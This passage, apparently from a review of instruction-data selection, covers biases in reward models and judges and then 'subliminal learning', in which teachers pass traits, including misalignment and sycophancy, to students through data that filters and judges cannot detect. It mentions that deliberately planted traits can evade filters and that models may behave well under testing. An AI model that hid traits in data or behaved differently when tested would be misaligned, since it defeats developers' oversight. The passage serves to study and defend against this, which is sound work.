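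CrowdSelect's reward model scores one response at a time, so the order of responses can't affect the scores, but the model might favor responses from its own family. It is built on Llama 3.1, and five of the 19 models that wrote the responses are Llama models. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that using many models reduces the biases of each, but acknowledge that the scores may carry over biases from the reward model. Their concern about the reward model is more convincing than their argument, since the selection depends on a single reward model.

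### When the test rewards the teacher's style

A benchmark can fail to reveal all these problems if its judge shares the preferences that shaped the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the judge is the teacher or a related model. They gave 30,000 instructions to each of three teachers (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's responses. The three teachers then served as judges, comparing the students with one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

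Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where A_i is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student i, and A_j is the same for student j. If the students are equally good and each wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

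These are the scores averaged over the two tests:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% means that changing the judge moves a student's win rate from about 38% to 62%, far more than most selection methods gain over a random baseline. But every large score involves Gemini, and the measure can't show which judge is biased. The two students' win rates add up to 100%, so when a judge favours its own student, the other student's win rate falls by the same amount. Perhaps all the judges favour their own students to some degree, or only Gemini does and the other two have similar preferences.

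Other results fit the idea that students copy features their teacher also rewards as a judge. Given an answer, a small classifier identified which of the three teachers had trained the student 82.4% of the time (chance is 33%), although the judges could barely recognise their own students' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was worst for the smallest students, which matters because most research on data selection uses small ones.

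Li, Sun and colleagues varied which model wrote the responses rather than which model selected them, but one of their experiments comes close to selection. In it, each model only chose the better of two existing responses, and the student learned from those choices through DPO. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the model wrote the responses itself. So choosing seems to pass on preferences less strongly than writing does, although the training method also changed. Choosing among 19 responses would presumably pass on more than choosing between two.

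Overlap between scorer and judge could also have inflated the earlier results for Pang and colleagues' students trained on data that GPT-4o-mini rated, and for the CrowdSelect baseline whose pairs DeepSeek rated. CrowdSelect's own scores are less likely to be inflated this way, since no DeepSeek model wrote or scored its training data.

The obvious remedy is to use a test judge unrelated to the teacher and to the scorer used for selection. Using a different model from the same company only partly solves the problem. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges, and to 2.8% with older related models. Correcting the judge's verdicts afterwards can also help. On comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4's rate of errors in favour of its own students was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of errors against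 them. Calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses widened it slightly. An unrelated judge may still favour long answers or lists as the scorer does, so at least one test should be scored by a program, as IFEval is.

### What the selection leaves out

Selection also makes some kinds of answer rarer, even when the scorer's preference against them is mild. Suppose that 20% of the responses to an instruction take an unusual approach and are just as good as the rest, but the scorer rates them half a standard deviation lower because they are unfamiliar. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 19 responses, only about 9% of the kept responses will take that approach, less than half the original share. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, which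 suggests that such a penalty is plausible, though the researchers didn't test unusual but correct answers separately.

A reward model's values depend partly on the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when the researchers trained new reward models on the two bases with identical preference data. The study tested single words rather than full responses, so the effect on a training set could be much smaller.

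An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, could balance these two tendencies. For CrowdSelect's instructions this would require almost no extra work, because the public dataset already contains scores from two reward models built on Llama and one built on Gemma. A developer could rank the 19 responses by each model's scores and average the ranks. The two Skywork models would probably still share some preferences for features such as jargon, and averaging would not remove those shared biases.

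Reward models seem to share a bias in political and social opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models' scores for answers to 493 American survey questions with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Averaging the seven models' scores would therefore keep much of this order. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group didn't correct this bias either. The models also favoured some stereotypes, but these differed between models, so an ensemble might help more there.

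The evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes a bias in reward models against African American Language. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same problems and answers, with the problems written in either Standard American English or African American English. The average preference was small. Standard American English scored higher on algorithm problems, while African American English scored slightly higher on logic and planning. Since only the dialect of the problems changed, the experiment is more relevant to which instructions are selected than to which responses are.

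Methods based on a model's loss may have a larger effect. Elle found that the average per-token loss of nine base models was about 0.56 higher on the African American English versions, which makes each token roughly 1.75 times less probable. If responses show a similar gap, GRAPE would almost always discard a response written in the dialect, because it keeps the response to which the student model assigns the highest probability. Selecting for high loss would instead favor the dialect response, regardless of its quality.

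The filtering of pretraining data provides a precedent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard filters remove minority dialects and languages with little available text, partly because language detectors misidentify them. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that an older word-based filter disproportionately removed African American Language. Those filters worked on human-written text, whereas synthetic instruction data probably contain little dialect to begin with. A developer who wants a student model to handle dialect may therefore need to add examples and exempt them from the general filter.

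### Auditing the selection

Comparing each kept response with a random response to the same instruction would reveal many of these biases. A program can count words, lists and bold text, and record which model wrote each response. If Llama models wrote 26% of the candidates but 45% of the kept responses, the developer would know to check for a bias toward Llama. The gap alone wouldn't prove a bias, because the Llama responses might be better.

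People have to settle that question, ideally by comparing pairs of responses without knowing which one the scorer chose. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong bias such as the judges' preference for flattery. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% takes about 400 pairs. People are also an imperfect standard. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Even careful readers can't detect a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.

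## Can a teacher's traits pass through data that look clean?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, where a model trained on another model's lists of numbers picked up its preference for owls. This matters for data selection because a judge can reject only what it can detect in the text.

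### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, and a filter dropped any reply that broke a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without the system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained another student on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, to check that training on numbers wasn't itself the cause.

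Students also acquired harmful behaviour in this way. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it acted against its developers' intentions. Its students became misaligned after training on its numbers, even when the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the filter kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

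Better filtering would probably not have helped. Cloud and colleagues prompted language models to look for the traits in the data and also showed the models many examples at once, but neither method detected the traits reliably. Inspecting the examples by hand didn't reveal them either.

The effect also depended on which model learned from the data. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message that would affect any model. Transfer between different GPT models generally failed too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. A shared starting point therefore matters more than a shared developer. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged when *Nature* published the study in 2026 that favourite animals and trees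 are simple traits, and that more complex ones may transfer differently.

### Why unrelated outputs can teach a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters, θ₀. The proof is short if the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through one small training step of size ε on a loss L_T, which is low when the trait is strong. Its parameters change by

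$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\, \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

This changes its output on every input, including unrelated ones. For an unrelated input x, the change is approximately JΔ_T, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student now takes one small step of size α towards the teacher's output on x:

$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether the two models moved in similar directions, multiply the steps together:

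$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \alpha\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Its loss on the trait changes by approximately

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

so the trait gets stronger, or at least no weaker, although the student saw nothing related to it.

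A model with two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0 shows how this works. Its preference for owls is 2a + b, and the number it outputs is a − b. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves a to 0.2 and b to 0.1, which raises its preference to 0.5 and its number to 0.1. A student trained to output 0.1 moves to a = 0.05 and b = −0.05, which raises its preference for owls to 0.05. In a different model, the preference might be a + 2b, and the same training would lower it to −0.05. This is why the theorem requires the teacher and student to share a starting point.

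The theorem covers only one small step, and it guarantees the direction in which the student moves but not how far. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over many steps, using an experiment from the original study. A small network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that training changes the teacher's extra outputs only because they share the rest of the network with the digit outputs.

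The student never saw a digit in training, yet over 100 runs it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% by chance. The training step that copied the teacher was almost unrelated to the step that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive 78% of the time. This very weak alignment was enough because it persisted through training. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs just as well.

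*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that transfer is weaker when the student sees only ordinary outputs. The teacher confused trousers with sandals, and the student was trained only on the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow, simple network acquired about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, while two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, acquired almost none. Transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved far from the starting point it shared with the student.

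### What carries the trait in a language model

The theorem doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, because the system prompt changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal states. While learning to imitate the teacher's numbers, the student develops a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired trait.

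This also helps explain which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, when adding a vector directly could change a model's stated favourite, students usually acquired the matching trait. A vector taken from one model was much less useful for predicting number lists from another, which fits the failures of transfer between models.

The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens of each response. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these out of training mostly removes the effect. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per response carried on average 67% of the measured signal for liking owls and 71% for malicious answers. But a developer needs to know the trait to find these tokens, so removing them doesn't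 work as a general filter.

Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that had a preference for wolves. They used LoRA and varied its rank, which sets how many parameters it adds. The student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 1, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …* disputes part of this, reporting transfer at every rank when the other settings are suitable.

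Results for the same model can conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), students based on Llama-3.1-8B named the teacher's favorite animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples instead of 10,000 and tuned the training settings separately for each kind of teacher. One failed attempt to transfer a trait is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

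*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives a stronger reason for this caution. Its method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable. On number lists from animal-loving teachers, SALVE produced a prompt naming the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also recovered the trait from data that had hardly changed the students trained on them. Some of those students did acquire the trait when Hu and colleagues altered the training, for instance by adjusting only the numbers that represent each token.

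### Does paraphrasing remove the signal?

Instruction data consist mostly of ordinary language, so Gisler and colleagues tested sentences instead of numbers. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They kept only the paraphrases that a judge scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. A second judge checked the accepted paraphrases for the animals with the strongest transfer and rejected about 2%. After training on 10,000 paraphrases, a student built on the same model chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been chance.

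The teacher's preference passed to its student even through sentences that contradicted it. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious or ugly, the student trained on those paraphrases still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A judge that checks only the meaning of the sentences would have approved this training set.

In these experiments, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases. A developer might instead have another model reword the data, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. But when Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues reworded the prompts in their biased data (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026), students often still acquired the trait. Having an unrelated model rewrite the responses should work better, since it replaces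 the tokens that carry the signal. That is an inference from the mechanism, and the rewriting model could add traits of its own.

Traits may also transfer between model families when the data cover broader subject matter. Gisler and colleagues report that other researchers achieved this with answers to Alpaca's questions, though the filtered text still contained associations with the trait that a careful reader might have noticed. Research on data poisoning suggests that someone who deliberately plants a trait can also get it past data filters.

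### When the biased model only selects

A judge model can influence a student through its choices, even if it writes none of the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a second copy, told to love a certain animal, chose among them. Fine-tuning a student on the chosen lists raised its preference for that animal over a control by 0.9 points for cats and 2.0 points for lions. Training with DPO, which also used the judge's least preferred lists, raised it by 5.5 points for cats and 9.5 points for lions.

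It makes sense that selection has a smaller effect, because choosing a response conveys less information than writing one. Magistrali and colleagues estimate that a teacher can encode hundreds of bits in a response it writes, while choosing one of 19 responses conveys at most log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits. Their judge's scores also targeted the preference unusually directly, because they measured how much more probable the animal prompt made each list. Ordinary quality scores depend on many other things, so a hidden preference should have less influence on them.

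A selector's bias can affect the chosen data more when the pool is large. Hu and colleagues used a selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, in which a model prompted with a description of a trait scores existing pairs of responses. A 1-billion-parameter model chose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way. Students trained on these pairs with DPO became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt, than students trained on random pairs. Four of the five students were unrelated to the model that made the selection, so the effect did cross model families here.

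*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reached a different result on that point. Its student models wrote invented syllables or numbers and were trained by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores alone. The judge's favourite animal measurably influenced the student in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another model family. Perhaps the results differ because real answers can vary in tone and attitude, which mean much the same to every model, whereas a preference for certain syllables may depend on one model's quirks.

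### What this means for panels and mixed teachers

A panel of judges can reject wrong answers and visible flattery, but adding judges is unlikely to expose a trait that none of them can detect. This is an inference, because the experiments tested classifiers and judges individually, not in panels.

Mixing teachers seems more promising, although these experiments used one biased teacher at a time and didn't test it. In the two-parameter example, if the owl-loving teacher writes one response in 19 and unbiased copies of the same model write the rest, a student that fits the average acquires a liking of 0.0026 instead of 0.05. In real models, the effect may not shrink in proportion. Hu and colleagues could recover traits from mixtures of biased and unrelated data, so dilution doesn't erase the signal. Mixing also can't help against a trait that most of the teachers share.

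Keeping the best-scoring response can undo some of the dilution. If 19 teachers' scores are normally distributed and one teacher averages a standard deviation above the others, that teacher will write about 24% of the selected responses instead of 5%. In the example, the student's liking for owls would rise from 0.0026 to 0.012. These figures are also calculated, not experimental results, and the effect only matters if the high-scoring teacher has an unwanted trait. A developer can limit the risk by capping each teacher's share of the selected data.

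The most useful precaution is probably to check which teachers share the student's starting weights. In GRA, for example, both Llama 3.1 and its offshoot Tulu 3 write responses, and one of the students is also Llama-3.1-8B. Nothing suggests that either teacher has a harmful trait, but GRA's benchmarks weren't designed to find one. GRAPE may carry more risk, because the best-fitting response will often come from a model closely related to the student. Excluding such teachers has a drawback, since students often learn well from models in their own family. CrowdSelect's main results come from full fine-tuning, which transmits little of a teacher's traits, according to Nief and colleagues.

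### Testing the student

Since filters can miss a trait in the data, a developer also has to look for it in the trained model. The simplest test, which follows the original experiments, is to ask the student the same questions as a control model trained on the same instructions but with another teacher's answers. Detecting small effects requires many answers. Gisler and colleagues collected 10,000 from each model, and the 2.1-point effect for wolves was still barely statistically significant.

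The result of a test can also depend on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with Qwen's standard system prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 13% with no system prompt. A test should therefore include both the prompts used in training and those the student will be given in use. It should also check for traits other than the one the developer suspects, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits transfer in related clusters, while the effect on the teacher's own trait varies widely. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a trait can appear during training and fade before the end, so testing only the final model may miss evidence that the data carry the trait.

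If a test finds a trait, the developer can remove the teacher responsible or change the training. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried the second option with a method they call liminal training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\, D(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to 0. Across five models trained on mathematics solutions, the penalty cut the average increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Mathematics accuracy improved almost as much as without the penalty, by 22.2 points compared with 23.0, although Llama-3-8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, however,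 the same method only reduced the student's accuracy from 55% to 49%, because the student learned faster again as the penalty faded.

Questions alone may not expose a model that behaves well during testing, so Cloud and colleagues recommend looking beyond behaviour. One way is to compare the model's internal states before and after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for 33 specially trained models, and an AI agent with access to the differences identified the purpose of the training much better than agents that could only question the models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training. For a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, the tokens that stood out included "kitten" and "furry". Both methods may work less well on ordinary instruction data because,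 according to the 2025 study, training on one narrow subject leaves unusually strong traces and varied data would leave much weaker ones.
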